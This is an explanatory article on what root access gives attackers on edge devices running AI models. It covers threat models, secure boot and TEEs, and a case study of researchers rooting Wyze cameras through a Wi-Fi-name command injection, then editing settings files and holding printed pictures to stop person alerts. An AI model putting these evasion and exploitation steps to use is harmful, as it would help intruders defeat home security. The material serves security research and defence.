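# What attackers gain from root access on devices that run AI models

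## How does an AI model run on a device, and what is root access?

An edge device is a product such as a camera, phone or robot that runs a machine-learning model on its own hardware instead of sending data to a server. Root access is the highest ordinary level of control over a device's operating system. Someone who has it can usually read and change nearly everything the operating system manages. On an edge device, this often includes the model, its input data and what the device does with the model's output.

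Manufacturers put the model on the device for practical reasons. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, list faster decisions, better privacy, lower bandwidth needs and the ability to work offline. Their examples range from wearable health monitors to autonomous drones. But the model then leaves a guarded data centre and ends up in hardware that strangers can buy, open and attack.

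A home security camera that sends an alert when a person comes to the door has most of the relevant parts and is simple enough to describe in full.

### One frame, from sensor to alert

The image sensor turns light into a grid of numbers called a frame. A driver (software that operates a specific hardware component) places the frame in working memory, or RAM, which is fast and loses its contents when the power goes off.

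The model expects an input of a fixed shape, so ordinary code usually has to resize the frame and rescale its pixel values first, a step called preprocessing. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) analyses the person detector in cameras made by Wyze, a budget home-security brand. One model in the study expected 448 by 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 344,064 numbers per frame.

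The device then runs the trained model on an input to get an output, which is called inference. The model is a series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, and passes the result on. A detector's final output is a list of objects, each with a label, the coordinates of a box around it and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "person" means the picture strongly matched the learned pattern, but the model isn't necessarily right nine times out of ten when it gives that score.

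In the last step, a program without any machine learning sends an alert if the score is above a threshold. The Wyze camera alerted its owner to a person only if the score was above 0.5, so a visitor who scored 0.45 would not trigger an alert even though the model had detected something. The thresholds and the names of the five object classes were stored in small settings files, separate from the weights.

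Two programs did this work. The camera's main program copied each frame into shared memory, a region of RAM that more than one program can access, with a short header giving the time and image size. A separate inference program read the frame, ran the model and sent back a message with the labels and boxes. Whether the owner's phone buzzed therefore depended on the preprocessing code, the shared memory, the settings files and the main program as well as the weights.

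### Model files, runtimes and accelerators

Between uses, the model sits in flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. It is normally a file holding the weights, the structure of the network and a description of its inputs and outputs. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research, lists the usual formats on phones: .tflite for Google's LiteRT, .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML and .pte for ExecuTorch. Developers often shrink the model before packaging it, for instance by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Some products don't use a standard format or even a separate file. Wyze's model, for example, was a block of data inside a software library, in the chip manufacturer's proprietary format.

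A runtime is the software that runs the model. It loads the model file, sets aside memory for intermediate results and sends each operation to hardware that can handle it, such as the main processor or a neural accelerator. A neural accelerator is a circuit built for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's work. Apple's Neural Engine is an example, and the newer of the two Wyze inference libraries relied on a different accelerator.

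To run the model, the device must hold the weights in usable form somewhere. Oesch and colleagues point out that a network can be encrypted in storage and pass its checks at start-up, and still expose its parameters while it runs.

Detection models can also be very small, taking up less storage than many phone photographs. *Edge AI Models*, a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, lists a person detector that needs about 1,251 kB of permanent storage and 838 kB of RAM on a 64-bit Arm processor, and takes 14 milliseconds per inference. A version for the Cortex-M7, a much weaker chip, needs 474 kB of storage and 388 kB of RAM but takes 480 milliseconds per inference, or roughly two frames a second.

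### Firmware, the kernel, ordinary users and root

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts it and runs its functions. In a typical Linux-based camera, it consists of a bootloader (the small program that runs first), the operating system and the manufacturer's own programs.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware directly and determines which programs may use which files, devices and parts of memory. The processor helps enforce these limits with privilege levels. On Arm chips, Azeria Labs, a security training firm, describes a user level for ordinary programs, a kernel level above it, and further levels for hypervisors (software that runs several operating systems side by side) and for a "secure monitor" that controls the whole system. A program at user level cannot take a frame from the sensor or open a file directly. It must send a request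 to the kernel, which checks which user the program belongs to.

Root, which is user number 0, is traditionally exempt from those checks. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* divides running programs into privileged ones, which belong to root and bypass all kernel permission checks, and unprivileged ones, which are subject to them. A program running as root still runs at the processor's user level, but the kernel grants its requests. Root is therefore separate from the kernel itself, and some of the protections described below depend on that separation.

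Linux can also split root's powers into pieces, called capabilities, and give a program only those it needs. This is meant to limit the harm a compromised program can do compared with one running as root. But one capability, meant for system administration, includes so many powers that the manual's nickname for it is "the new root".

An attacker who gets onto a device doesn't always have root access. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, notes that attackers often enter with unprivileged access and need higher permissions to reach their goal. It calls the methods for gaining those permissions "privilege escalation". Suppose the camera's video-streaming service has a flaw and runs under a limited account. An attacker who exploits the flaw can do what that account can do, which might include watching the stream but not opening the model file. The attacker could then get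 root by exploiting a second weakness, perhaps a careless setting or a bug in the kernel.

Sometimes an attacker who gets into a device doesn't need to escalate privileges to gain root access. MITRE's separate list of threats to embedded devices has one entry for privilege escalation through the operating system or kernel, and another for untrusted programs that can already access privileged functions. The Wyze cameras were closer to the second case. Tracey and colleagues found a flaw in the Wi-Fi set-up process, and the first command they ran through it ran as root.

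### What root can normally read and change

On the camera, the capabilities listed in the manual let root ignore file permissions, so it can read the model file, the settings and any saved video, and overwrite them wherever the storage is writable. Root can also read and change the memory of other running programs, which holds the loaded weights, the current frame and the latest scores. It can stop the inference program and run another in its place.

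Root can also load kernel modules, pieces of code that run inside the kernel with the kernel's powers. On a device with no further protection, root can therefore easily gain those powers. mjg59, a blogger on Linux security, explains that on devices that check their software at start-up, root can patch the running kernel, then leave behind a program that reapplies the patch after every restart. The stored copy of the kernel is unchanged, so it still passes the check.

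### What may still be out of reach

**Secure boot** is a start-up process that runs only software with a valid signature. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the manufacturer burns a public key into the chip and the device uses it to check the firmware before running it. On phones, the check has several stages. Android's *Verified Boot* starts from a root of trust protected by hardware, then moves through the bootloader to the system partitions (separate sections of storage), and each stage verifies the next before handing over control.

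The check relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. According to Android's *Use Verified Boot*, the device loads a small partition whole, computes its hash and refuses to start if the result differs from the signed value. Hashing a large system volume whole would be slow and drain the battery, so Android checks each block only when something reads it, according to *Implement dm-verity*. Someone with root access may be able to write to such a volume, but the device will reject the altered block.

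This prevents an attacker from making lasting changes to the signed software, but an attacker with root can still read that software or change a program already loaded into RAM. To keep access permanently, the attacker might therefore try to reinstall an older, signed version with a known vulnerability. Android's rollback protection counters this by keeping a tamper-evident record of the newest version the device has run and preventing older ones from starting.

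A signed system volume protects only the files stored on it. Wyze's cameras downloaded the inference program, the library containing the model and the settings files from the company's servers and kept them in a temporary directory, so a signed system volume on its own would not have covered any of them.

A read-only system volume is a much weaker barrier without signature checks, because an attacker with root access can often change how the system attaches its storage. Tracey and colleagues found that the camera's main library folder was read-only and got around this by running their program from a separate directory tree.

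Linux has an optional feature, called lockdown, that is meant to keep even root out of the kernel. According to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it blocks direct access to the running kernel's memory and accepts only kernel modules with a valid signature. It arrived in Linux 5.4 and turns on automatically only on certain machines that boot in a secure mode. Cheap devices may well lack it. The researchers compiled their tools for the Wyze camera against Linux 3.10, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the camera's kernel predates lockdown by years.

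Android uses a system named SELinux to apply mandatory access rules to every program, including those running as root, and denies anything the rules do not explicitly allow. It has enforced these rules in full since version 5.0. Root access can therefore give an attacker much less control over a recent phone than over a camera, at least until the attacker also controls the kernel, which enforces the rules.

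**A trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. Arm's version, TrustZone, reserves ranges of physical memory for it. According to Azeria Labs, code in the normal part of the system cannot access that memory, even from the kernel, but code in the TEE can read and modify the normal part. A TEE is therefore designed to prevent root from reading or changing any keys or model weights that stay inside it. However, TEEs on edge devices usually have little memory, so most designs run only part of a model inside.

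### Devices with no boundary to cross

Everything so far assumes that the device distinguishes root from other users, but many of the smallest devices don't. They use microcontrollers, small computers that combine processor, memory and input/output circuits on a single chip. Huckelberry and colleagues compare two devices used in the same family of AI benchmarks: a Samsung Galaxy S24, with 8 GB of memory and a 3.2 GHz clock, and a microcontroller board, with 640 KB of memory and a 120 MHz clock. A model such as Fraunhofer's smaller person detector can still fit on such a board.

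*SoK* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes the software on such chips as typically monolithic, with the application, drivers, libraries and sometimes a small real-time kernel in one image that often runs in an endless loop. The chips also lack the page-based memory protection that phones and computers use to keep programs apart.

Arm's Cortex-M, the most widely used family of 32-bit microcontrollers, offers a simpler memory protection unit and a choice between privileged and unprivileged execution, but manufacturers rarely use them. Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, analysed 1,797 firmware images from real products and found that only 10 (0.56%) ran any code at the unprivileged level and only 24 used any form of memory protection unit. About four-fifths of the images were for chips from one vendor, Nordic, and the sample was not specific to AI products. The exact percentage may therefore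 differ for devices that run AI models, but it would have to be far higher for these protections to be common.

In the standard version of FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system, all tasks run at the same privilege level, and *SMARM+* (2026) notes that a compromised task can therefore reach all system resources. Developers also seem to see little need for privilege separation. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), a study of two years of embedded-security competitions, found that no team had separated privileges, even though the competitions were about security. Some participants thought privilege separation only made sense on a device with an operating system, and one team preferred to concentrate on avoiding bugs.

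That is risky, because without the boundary a bug anywhere in the firmware may compromise the whole system. More than half of the Cortex-M software flaws that Tan and colleagues classified were in communication code such as Bluetooth and internet protocols, the part most exposed to outsiders. An attacker who can run code through such a flaw on a typical microcontroller has no separate root access to gain, because that code can already reach the sensor data, the weights and the output.

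## Which attackers do threat models assume, and what do they want?

A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, what the attacker can do and which attacks are out of scope. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, define it mainly by what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much of the system they control. They also want designers to name the threats they are ignoring, since a determined and well-equipped attacker can break nearly any system. Their model of the internet assumes attackers control the network but not the computers communicating over it, which excludes an attacker with root access on an edge device.

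Assets are the things worth protecting. PSA JSA's *Smart Camera SESIP Profile* (2022), an example for manufacturers from a group that includes the chip designer Arm and several security-testing companies, lists a camera's assets and the protection each one needs. The video stream needs secrecy and integrity (nobody can change it without permission). The settings that determine which events trigger a notification need only integrity. An AI model, if the camera has one, often needs both. The list also includes processor time, bandwidth and storage, because some attackers only want a machine for mining cryptocurrency or attacking other machines. Exein's *Threat modeling physical AI* (2026), from a company that sells device security, adds motors, locks and anything else an AI device can move.

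Oesch and colleagues argue that a security claim should also state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices. For example, the claim that a camera resists model theft means little unless readers know whether the attacker had one camera for an afternoon or fifty for a year.

### Four ways to sort attackers

Researchers classify the attackers of on-device models differently depending on what they are studying. Oesch and colleagues classify them by the access they need. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), which studies the models built into Apple's operating systems, classifies them mostly by their privileges on the device. Huang and colleagues, in their survey of AI on phones, classify them by the part of the inference process they interfere with. *All You Need to Know About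 On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) covers only model extraction, which means obtaining a model's weights and structure or a working imitation, and classifies attackers by where they get the information.

| Scheme | Attackers | Where root falls | Left out or treated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesch and colleagues | A1 chooses inputs and sees outputs. A2 controls an application, the operating system or a driver. A3 holds the device and can read its storage, use debug ports or measure its power use. A4 has a laboratory and can open the chip. | A2, together with attackers who control only one application | Supply-chain compromise, stolen signing keys |
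| Agyemang and colleagues | A1 is an ordinary app that the system confines. A2a has root on a running, unmodified device. A2b controls the start-up process. A3 sends messages or media from elsewhere. | A2a and A2b | Malicious models sent through Apple's own channels, interception of model downloads, Apple insiders |
| Huang and colleagues | Input-level attackers control the data the model receives. Model-level attackers can read or change the model file. Execution-level attackers can watch or disturb the model as it runs. | No class of its own; root can usually act at all three levels | General app flaws and cloud-only attacks, unless they directly affect on-device inference |
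| Nayan and colleagues | App-based attackers take the model from an app's files. Device-based attackers read it from memory. Communication-based attackers infer it from data passing between components, or from signs such as power use. Model-based attackers send queries and train an imitation. | Closest to device-based | Every attack except extraction |

The labels are easy to mix up. The label A3 means an attacker who holds the device in one scheme and an attacker who may never go near it in another. Huang and colleagues' "model-level" attacker has the model file, while Nayan and colleagues' "model-based" attacker has only the model's answers. Plain descriptions such as "root on a victim's camera" are harder to confuse.

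Oesch and colleagues warn against assuming that each class of attacker can do everything the previous one could. Some attacks that cause hardware faults need only software, and someone holding a device doesn't automatically control its trusted execution environment (TEE).

A single attacker may also move between classes. Nayan and colleagues imagine an attacker, Alice, who wants the model in an Android health app. She unpacks the app and finds that the developer has encrypted the model. She then runs the app and looks for a decrypted copy in memory, but the developer has confined the model to a TEE. Next she tries to recover the model from the data passing in and out of the TEE. When that fails, she sends the model chosen inputs and trains an imitation on its outputs. Root would help most with the two middle steps, since she could unpack the app or query the model without it.

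### Whose device is it?

What an attacker gains from root depends heavily on who owns the device. Attackers who buy their own cameras can take as long as they like, open the cases and ruin a few units. They can learn how the product works and copy what it contains, but they don't get video from anyone else's camera.

Huang and colleagues make a similar point about phones, where attacks on the model file are often practical because attackers can work on their own installation. Watching a model run is also practical on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on someone else's. It is even less realistic to assume that the attacker controls the model's inputs, because the phone's user normally decides what the camera sees. Copying a model therefore doesn't let an attacker put a doctored image in front of a victim's device.

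Getting root on a victim's device usually requires a flaw that the attacker can reach from outside. For example, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Olivier Laflamme got root on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. An attacker may find such a flaw by studying a purchased unit, then use it on other people's units, so the two situations are often stages of one attack.

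Physical possession is separate from both. Someone holding a camera may be able to read its storage chip or use a debug port without having root. PSA JSA's profile has two levels of protection and requires resistance to physical attack only at the higher one. A camera could therefore meet the lower level and still be vulnerable to anyone with simple tools and some time, which matters if it is mounted outside a front door, where strangers can reach it.

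### Runtime root and boot-chain control

Agyemang and colleagues divide root access into two classes because Apple keeps many of its models on a sealed system volume, which the device checks when it starts.

Runtime root is root access on a running, otherwise unmodified device. In their definition, an attacker with runtime root can read every model file and write to unsealed storage, but cannot make the sealed volume writable. Boot-chain control is control over the series of programs that start the device. It lets an attacker suspend the seal and make changes that survive a restart.

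Agyemang and colleagues altered models on a jailbroken test device (one with Apple's restrictions removed), but restarting it restored the originals. They infer that an attacker who controls the boot chain could make such changes last, because they found no later check on individual model files.

The distinction doesn't matter for the models that Apple delivers as downloads, because they are stored outside the system volume, as the Wyze camera's model was. A cheap camera may also have no start-up check, in which case an attacker with ordinary root might edit the start-up files and keep access indefinitely.

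How much an attacker benefits from persistence depends on their aim. A burglar may need access for only one evening, but someone who wants months of video needs access that survives restarts. Otherwise they must break in again after each restart, which works only until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

### One device or the whole fleet

Root normally applies to one device, but the attacker may find something on it that other devices share.

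An attacker may want root access to one device in order to steal a credential, such as a digital certificate, that works on others. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reported that an attacker could take a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and use it to run root commands on others in the same Amazon cloud region.

Attackers may also want the model itself. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a cross-node attack. The attacker extracts the model from one device, which gives them white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and weights. They use this to design an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong, and then try it on other devices running the same model. The attacker doesn't need root on those devices, but does need a way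 to feed them the altered input.

In a preliminary test on a simple network, Zhang and colleagues found that existing defences gave some protection against an attacker who knew nothing about the target's internals. If the attacker already had the model from another device, the only effective defence was retraining the model with different settings, which takes considerable resources. They were considering phone apps, but an attacker could also get the model from another device when a manufacturer ships the same detector in every camera.

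### What the attackers want

A competitor who wants to copy a model can do all the work on a purchased device. Nayan and colleagues note that a leaked model gives others the benefit of its owner's spending on research and development. They also found that unpacking app files works on a large scale, while reading models from memory is slow, only partly automatic and sometimes dependent on luck. For instance, an app might require registration before it loads its model. That would hinder someone collecting thousands of models, but a competitor may want only one and can work on it for weeks. After extracting the model, the competitor still has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean.

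A fraudster might want to pass a face check by giving the model a false image. Huang and colleagues consider control over inputs a demanding assumption because users normally choose them, but here the user is the attacker. With root on their own phone, the fraudster could replace the camera's frame before it reaches the model. The harm falls on the bank or other service that relied on the result, not on the phone's owner. A copied model could also help, since the fraudster could first test false images on it in private.

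A burglar wants a particular camera to send no alerts at a particular time. Root on that camera would let them raise the alert threshold or stop the inference program without understanding the model. Without root on that camera, they could buy the same product and search for clothing or a printed pattern that its model misses. This is much more work, and many burglars would probably cover the lens instead.

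A spy wants a camera's video and has little interest in its AI model. *rCamInspector* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden cameras, assumes a remote attacker who can turn on a camera, send its video elsewhere and choose when to start and stop, all without the owner's knowledge. Root access to the camera could give an attacker that control, but a spy who wants many feeds might do better to attack the camera company. Oesch and colleagues cite the 2021 breach of Verkada, a security-camera firm, in which hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras after the firm had failed to use strong passwords, encryption and proper network controls.

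Some people who root a device own it and want to modify it. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Azdoufal extracted the security token meant to prove he owned that vacuum, and DJI's servers responded as if it covered nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The fault lay in the servers, not in root access, but the case shows how an owner with harmless intentions can accidentally find a secret or a flaw that affects other owners.

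Threat models differ on whether to trust the device's owner. PSA JSA's profile treats the owner as the camera's administrator and assumes that the administrator is not hostile. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which analyses a way of running models in a TEE, treats the company distributing the model as trusted and the device as untrusted. Each approach is reasonable for its purpose, because the profile mainly protects the owner's video from outsiders, whereas the TEE design protects a company's model from whoever has the device. A manufacturer that wants both protections cannot assume a trustworthy owner and then claim that its model is safe from customers.

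### Does root already mean total loss?

A sceptic might say that listing what attackers might do to the model adds nothing, because an attacker with root can do anything.

Raymond Chen (2026), a veteran Windows engineer at Microsoft, states this view best in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. He describes a vulnerability report that an attacker could turn off security features by changing certain Windows settings. Only an administrator, roughly the Windows equivalent of root, can change those settings. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because it opens from the inside. He argues that if the attacker already has full control, "it's not surprising that they control everything".

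Many security researchers accept this reasoning in practice. Agyemang and colleagues found no integrity check on model weights at run time but chose not to report this to Apple, because exploiting the gap requires root. Even PSA JSA's profile is partly consistent with this reasoning, since an attacker who takes over a camera through flawed firmware indirectly threatens every asset the profile lists.

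The objection is basically right for a single device with no protection beyond ordinary user accounts. Someone who can replace the whole inference program gains little from being able to edit the model's weights too, except perhaps stealth. The manufacturer should spend its time preventing attackers from gaining root access.

But Chen's argument covers only an attacker gaining more power over a machine they already control, not what they learn there about other machines. An attacker who roots a camera they bought harms other people only when that camera contains a credential or a model that is also used in those people's homes. The attacker had no access to the victims' devices at the start.

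Sharing secrets across devices is an old mistake that isn't specific to AI. For credentials, the well-known remedy is to give each device its own. A shared model is harder to get rid of. The device needs the weights to work, and Oesch and colleagues note that giving each device a different model adds costs in training, testing and updates. Using different models may not even help much, because adversarial examples often work on models that were trained independently. The company also cannot recall copied weights the way it can revoke a stolen credential.

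Some devices have protections designed to hold against root, so root access does not give an attacker total control of them. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* aims to keep the model secret even from an attacker who fully controls the ordinary operating system and its connections to the trusted execution environment (TEE). PSA JSA's profile likewise requires the camera's applications to be isolated from its secure area, and suggests keeping the AI model or the video-signing keys in that area.

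These designs also exclude some attackers. The TEE analysis assumes that the device starts securely, that the TEE keeps its memory secret and that nobody interferes while the device first receives the model. It does not cover an attacker who gets in before that point. Still, with a design like this, what root can do has to be assessed separately for each asset. Rescorla and Korver wrote in 2003 that protecting against a compromised computer is extraordinarily difficult, but that protocol designers can limit the damage.

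### A threat model for a home camera

Suppose a home camera runs Linux and a person detector, checks its signed system software at start-up and has no TEE. It stores the model and alert settings as ordinary files outside the signed volume, and every unit has the same model. The manufacturer is honest, its signing keys are safe and the attacker has no chip laboratory. Attacks on the manufacturer's servers are out of scope unless they start with something taken from a camera.

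| Asset | Access needed | Gain | Does the gain reach other devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Root on a purchased camera, or direct access to its storage | A competitor gets a copy of the detector. A burglar can use it to look for inputs that the detector misses. | Yes. The copy reveals how every camera with that model is likely to respond. |
| Video stream | Root on the victim's camera | A spy can watch live and saved video. | No |
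| Alert settings | Root on the victim's camera, even if it lasts only until a restart | A burglar can stop notifications while the camera appears to work. | No |
| Frames entering the model | Root on the victim's camera | A burglar can show the detector an empty porch. | No |
| Integrity of the weights | Root on the victim's camera | The detector fails in cases the attacker chooses, possibly for months. | No, unless the attacker can also send updates to other cameras. |
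| Credentials | Root on any camera, including a purchased one | The attacker can pose as that camera. If it belongs to a victim, they may also get the home's Wi-Fi password. | Only if cameras share a credential, or the server accepts one camera's credential for another. |
| Processor and bandwidth | Root on the victim's camera | The attacker can mine cryptocurrency or attack other machines. | Not directly, but the camera can be a base for attacks on the home network. |

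What an attacker gains from root depends on what the threat model assumes about the device. If the manufacturer moved the model files onto the signed volume, an attacker with runtime root could still copy the stored weights but could no longer make a lasting change to them. If it ran the whole detector inside a TEE, root alone should no longer reveal the weights either. The attacker could still watch the video or swap frames if they passed through ordinary memory on their way to the detector, and could still suppress the alert if an ordinary program sent it.

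## What did researchers find when they rooted an AI home camera?

The Wyze camera examples above come from a study by Tracey and colleagues at HiddenLayer, who got root access to the cameras and then turned to the AI model. They published the study in August 2024 and presented it at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. HiddenLayer sells security software for AI models and promotes it at the end of one of the study's advisories, *Wyze Cam v4 Vulnerability Report* (2024), so the company had an interest in making attacks on AI look serious. But the attacks that worked best needed hardly any machine learning, and the researchers called the most eye-catching attack impractical.

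The researchers studied the Wyze V3, V3 Pro and V4. Wyze sells cheap cameras, and its first cost $19.99 in 2017, according to *Cost-Efficient, High-Quality AI for Consumer-Grade Smart Home Cameras*, a talk by the company's chief scientist (Chen, 2024). The researchers mainly wanted to map how the cameras' AI worked. They mostly report single demonstrations and don't say how often each attack succeeded.

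### Root on an older V3

The researchers started with the Wyze V3 because other people had already done much of the work. Wyze published its firmware on its support site, where anyone could download and analyze it. Hobbyists had written tools for getting a command line on the cameras. Wyze had also been a target at the 2023 Pwn2Own contest in Toronto, where competitors win prizes for breaking into products. Working attacks on older firmware had since appeared online. The researchers used one of the hobbyist tools to get root on a V3 with an old firmware version.

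The V3 has secure boot, so owners can't load modified firmware from a memory card, as they could with the earlier V2, according to *Wyze Cam*, a page on the personal wiki leo.leung.xyz. The hobbyists found other routes.

With root access, the researchers could compare the downloaded firmware with the files on a running camera, and the differences led them to the AI. A temporary directory on the camera held ten files, including a short plain-text start-up script. From the script, they learned which file was the inference program and that it read two settings files. A software library in the same directory contained a large block of data whose name suggested a person detector.

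Wyze listed on-camera AI as a feature of the V3 Pro but not the V3, so the researchers wanted to know whether it worked the same way on both cameras. They deleted the V3's AI files, ran the program that downloads them and recorded the network traffic. The traffic was encrypted, but root access let them make the camera save the secrets needed to decrypt it. The camera's requests to Wyze's servers included its model and firmware version, which are public for every Wyze product. The researchers then downloaded the AI files for both cameras from Wyze.

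Root access on one old V3 was enough for the researchers to get the AI files for a different camera, which they had not yet broken into. This finding may matter more to a competitor than any of the later experiments. Someone who already knew the form of the requests could presumably have got the files without owning a camera, unless the requests also carried a secret that the researchers don't mention.

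### Decoding the model

The researchers did not recognize the format of the block of data. They learned how to read it by reverse engineering the V3's inference library, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The library's loading function could load a model from a file or directly from memory. This explained why there was no separate model file and confirmed that the block was the model.

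The block began with a header that identified the format, marked the model's input and output, and gave the input's shape. The layers came after the header. The researchers wrote a short script to list all this and learned from it what image size the model expected. The settings files gave the five classes: person, vehicle, pet, package and face.

The researchers searched online and found that the format belonged to Magik, an AI toolkit from Ingenic, which makes the camera's chip. They also found a public collection of Ingenic's libraries and example models, with tools for converting models from common formats into Ingenic's own. The format slowed them down, but it was a poor way to keep a model secret.

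The researchers' script could read the older format on the V3, but the V3 Pro used a newer library with a different format and different layers. The researchers don't report decoding the newer format or getting a copy of either model to work on another computer. They used the camera itself for their attacks.

### A Wi-Fi name that the camera ran as a command

The hobbyist tool had worked on the V3, but the researchers' real target was the V3 Pro. They got in through its logs, the files that record what a device has done. Wyze's support pages explain how to save a camera's logs to a memory card so that staff can diagnose faults. The logs were encrypted, but the firmware included the encryption program, which contained the key. The researchers found the same key in the other Wyze firmware they checked.

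The decrypted logs listed commands the camera had run, one of which included the Wi-Fi network's name exactly as the owner had entered it.

This is a classic mistake known as command injection. During set-up, the camera's software inserted the Wi-Fi name into a text command and passed it to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning to a shell, so a name that contains them can end the intended command and begin another. Wyze's software didn't remove or neutralise these characters. Because the set-up software ran as root, the attacker's command did too.

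Owners set up a V3 Pro by showing it a QR code from the Wyze app. The code contains the network name. The researchers put a harmless test command in the name, showed the camera the code and found proof on the memory card that the command had run as root.

Working through the network name was still inconvenient, because network names are short and the altered name stopped the camera from joining the Wi-Fi. The researchers solved both problems by putting a longer script on the memory card to connect the camera to the network and let them log in remotely. This method required someone to hold the camera, put it in set-up mode and insert a card. A researcher or a competitor who has bought the camera can do this easily, but a burglar would find it much harder.

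Wyze had fixed the flaw before the researchers could report it. Wyze's *Release Notes & Firmware* describes the V3 Pro update of 16 January 2024 only as "Security Improvements", with a note about app versions. The researchers left their own camera on the old firmware. The V3 had the same type of flaw, which attackers could also exploit through a QR code to gain root, according to OpenCVE's vulnerability database entry *Wyze Cam v3 Wi-Fi SSID OS Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2024).

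### The same flaw in a newer camera

Wyze released the V4 in March 2024, while the study was under way, and had not yet put its firmware online. The researchers therefore removed the flash storage chip from the circuit board and read the firmware from it with a chip programmer. They practised on a V3 Pro first, because they had several of those and only one V4.

The researchers were astonished to find that the V4's firmware contained the flaw Wyze had already fixed in the V3 Pro. The V4's first firmware is dated 26 March 2024, ten weeks after Wyze fixed the V3 Pro. The most likely explanation is that Wyze built it from an older copy of shared code, although only the company could confirm that.

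The attack was almost the same, except that the V4 receives the network name from the phone over Bluetooth. According to HiddenLayer's *Crafted WiFI network name (SSID) leads to arbitrary command injection* (2024), an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, and the flawed code ran during set-up. The V4 saved the altered name, so the command ran again after each restart. When the researchers put a restart command in the name, the camera restarted endlessly and they couldn't stop it. They reported the flaw, now CVE-2024-37066, and Wyze fixed it in July 2024.

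When the researchers read the V3 Pro's chip, they also found six model files that were missing from the firmware on Wyze's website. The file names suggested face capture, vehicle detection and number plates. None of the camera's programs referred to these files, and the camera kept working normally after the researchers deleted them. A thief who copies every model on a device may therefore get some that the product doesn't use.

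### Turning the camera into a test bench

Root access gave the researchers the V3 Pro's detector, but they also wanted to choose its input and see its exact output. They first wrote a small program that loaded Wyze's inference library and gave it an image. They had to run the program on the camera because the library needed Ingenic's neural accelerator, which their emulator (software that imitates other hardware) could not reproduce. The program drew boxes in the wrong places, and its detections were unreliable.

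The researchers' second, better idea was to use Wyze's own inference program, which already worked. They placed a relay between it and the camera's main program and recorded the messages the two exchanged. The messages contained no confidence scores, so the researchers modified the inference program to write its scores to a log.

Then they bypassed the main program. They gave the inference program a separate region of shared memory so that frames from the camera's lens could not interfere with their own images. They also set up network connections for sending images, requesting detections, reading the log and restarting the program. A script on an ordinary computer used these connections and drew the resulting boxes and scores on each picture.

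The researchers saw the model's outputs in much more detail than a customer does, but they still didn't have white-box access. An attacker in front of an unmodified camera learns only whether an alert arrives. If a trick lowers the person score from 0.9 to 0.6, the alert still arrives and the trick seems to have failed. On a rooted camera, the attacker can see from the lower score that the trick nearly worked, and can keep adjusting it.

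The researchers first covered parts of a photograph to find out what the detector needed to detect a person. A face alone was not enough.

### Changing two settings files

The researchers' simplest and most effective attack was to edit the two settings files. Changing the confidence thresholds suppressed detections the camera would otherwise have reported, and changing the labels made it report a person as a package. The edits left the model's weights unchanged and required no knowledge of machine learning beyond what the files contained.

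SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report on the DEF CON talk, describes this as manipulating the camera's firmware so that it identifies a face as a box. The study is more specific, and the difference matters for defence because signing the main firmware would not have protected the separately downloaded settings files.

Raising the threshold would probably help a burglar more than swapping labels, because the effect of a swap depends on the owner's notification settings. Wyze's iPhone app has had separate switches for people, vehicles, packages and pets since January 2022. If a person is labeled as a package, an owner who has turned off package alerts would get no alert, but one who has left them on might open the app to look for a delivery and see a stranger at the door.

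More than a phone notification may depend on the detection result. Chen describes a Wyze monitoring service in which detecting a person prompts a human to check the video and either dismiss the event or trigger an alarm. If an attacker suppresses the detection that starts this process, nobody checks the video. However, Chen says that Wyze's camera and cloud models work together and doesn't specify which makes that first detection. The researchers did not test the service.

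They also don't say whether their changes survived a restart. The changes probably didn't, because the files were in a temporary directory, which Linux devices often clear when they restart, and the camera had a program for downloading fresh copies. An attacker would then need some way to make the edits again. On the V4, the saved Wi-Fi name could in principle run a script at each start, but on the V3 Pro a name like that had kept the camera off the network, which most owners would notice.

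### Holding up a picture of a car

The researchers also tested whether someone could fool the detector without changing the camera. They began on a computer, placing pictures of other objects over photographs of a person and running the edited images through their test bench. After finding pictures and positions that greatly lowered the person score, they printed a few of the pictures and held them up in real life.

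| Picture held in front of the person | Person score | Score for the pictured object | Person score after masking out the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.87 (vehicle) | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.74 (pet) | 0.81 |

The last column is the most informative. A large board hides part of the body, which might have been enough to make the detector miss the person. To check, Tracey and colleagues digitally masked out the car and the dog in the same photographs. The person was no easier to see, but the score was above 0.8 both times, so the picture on the board mattered much more than the board's presence. This is a good control, but they reported only one photograph for each picture, so it can't show how large the effect usually is.

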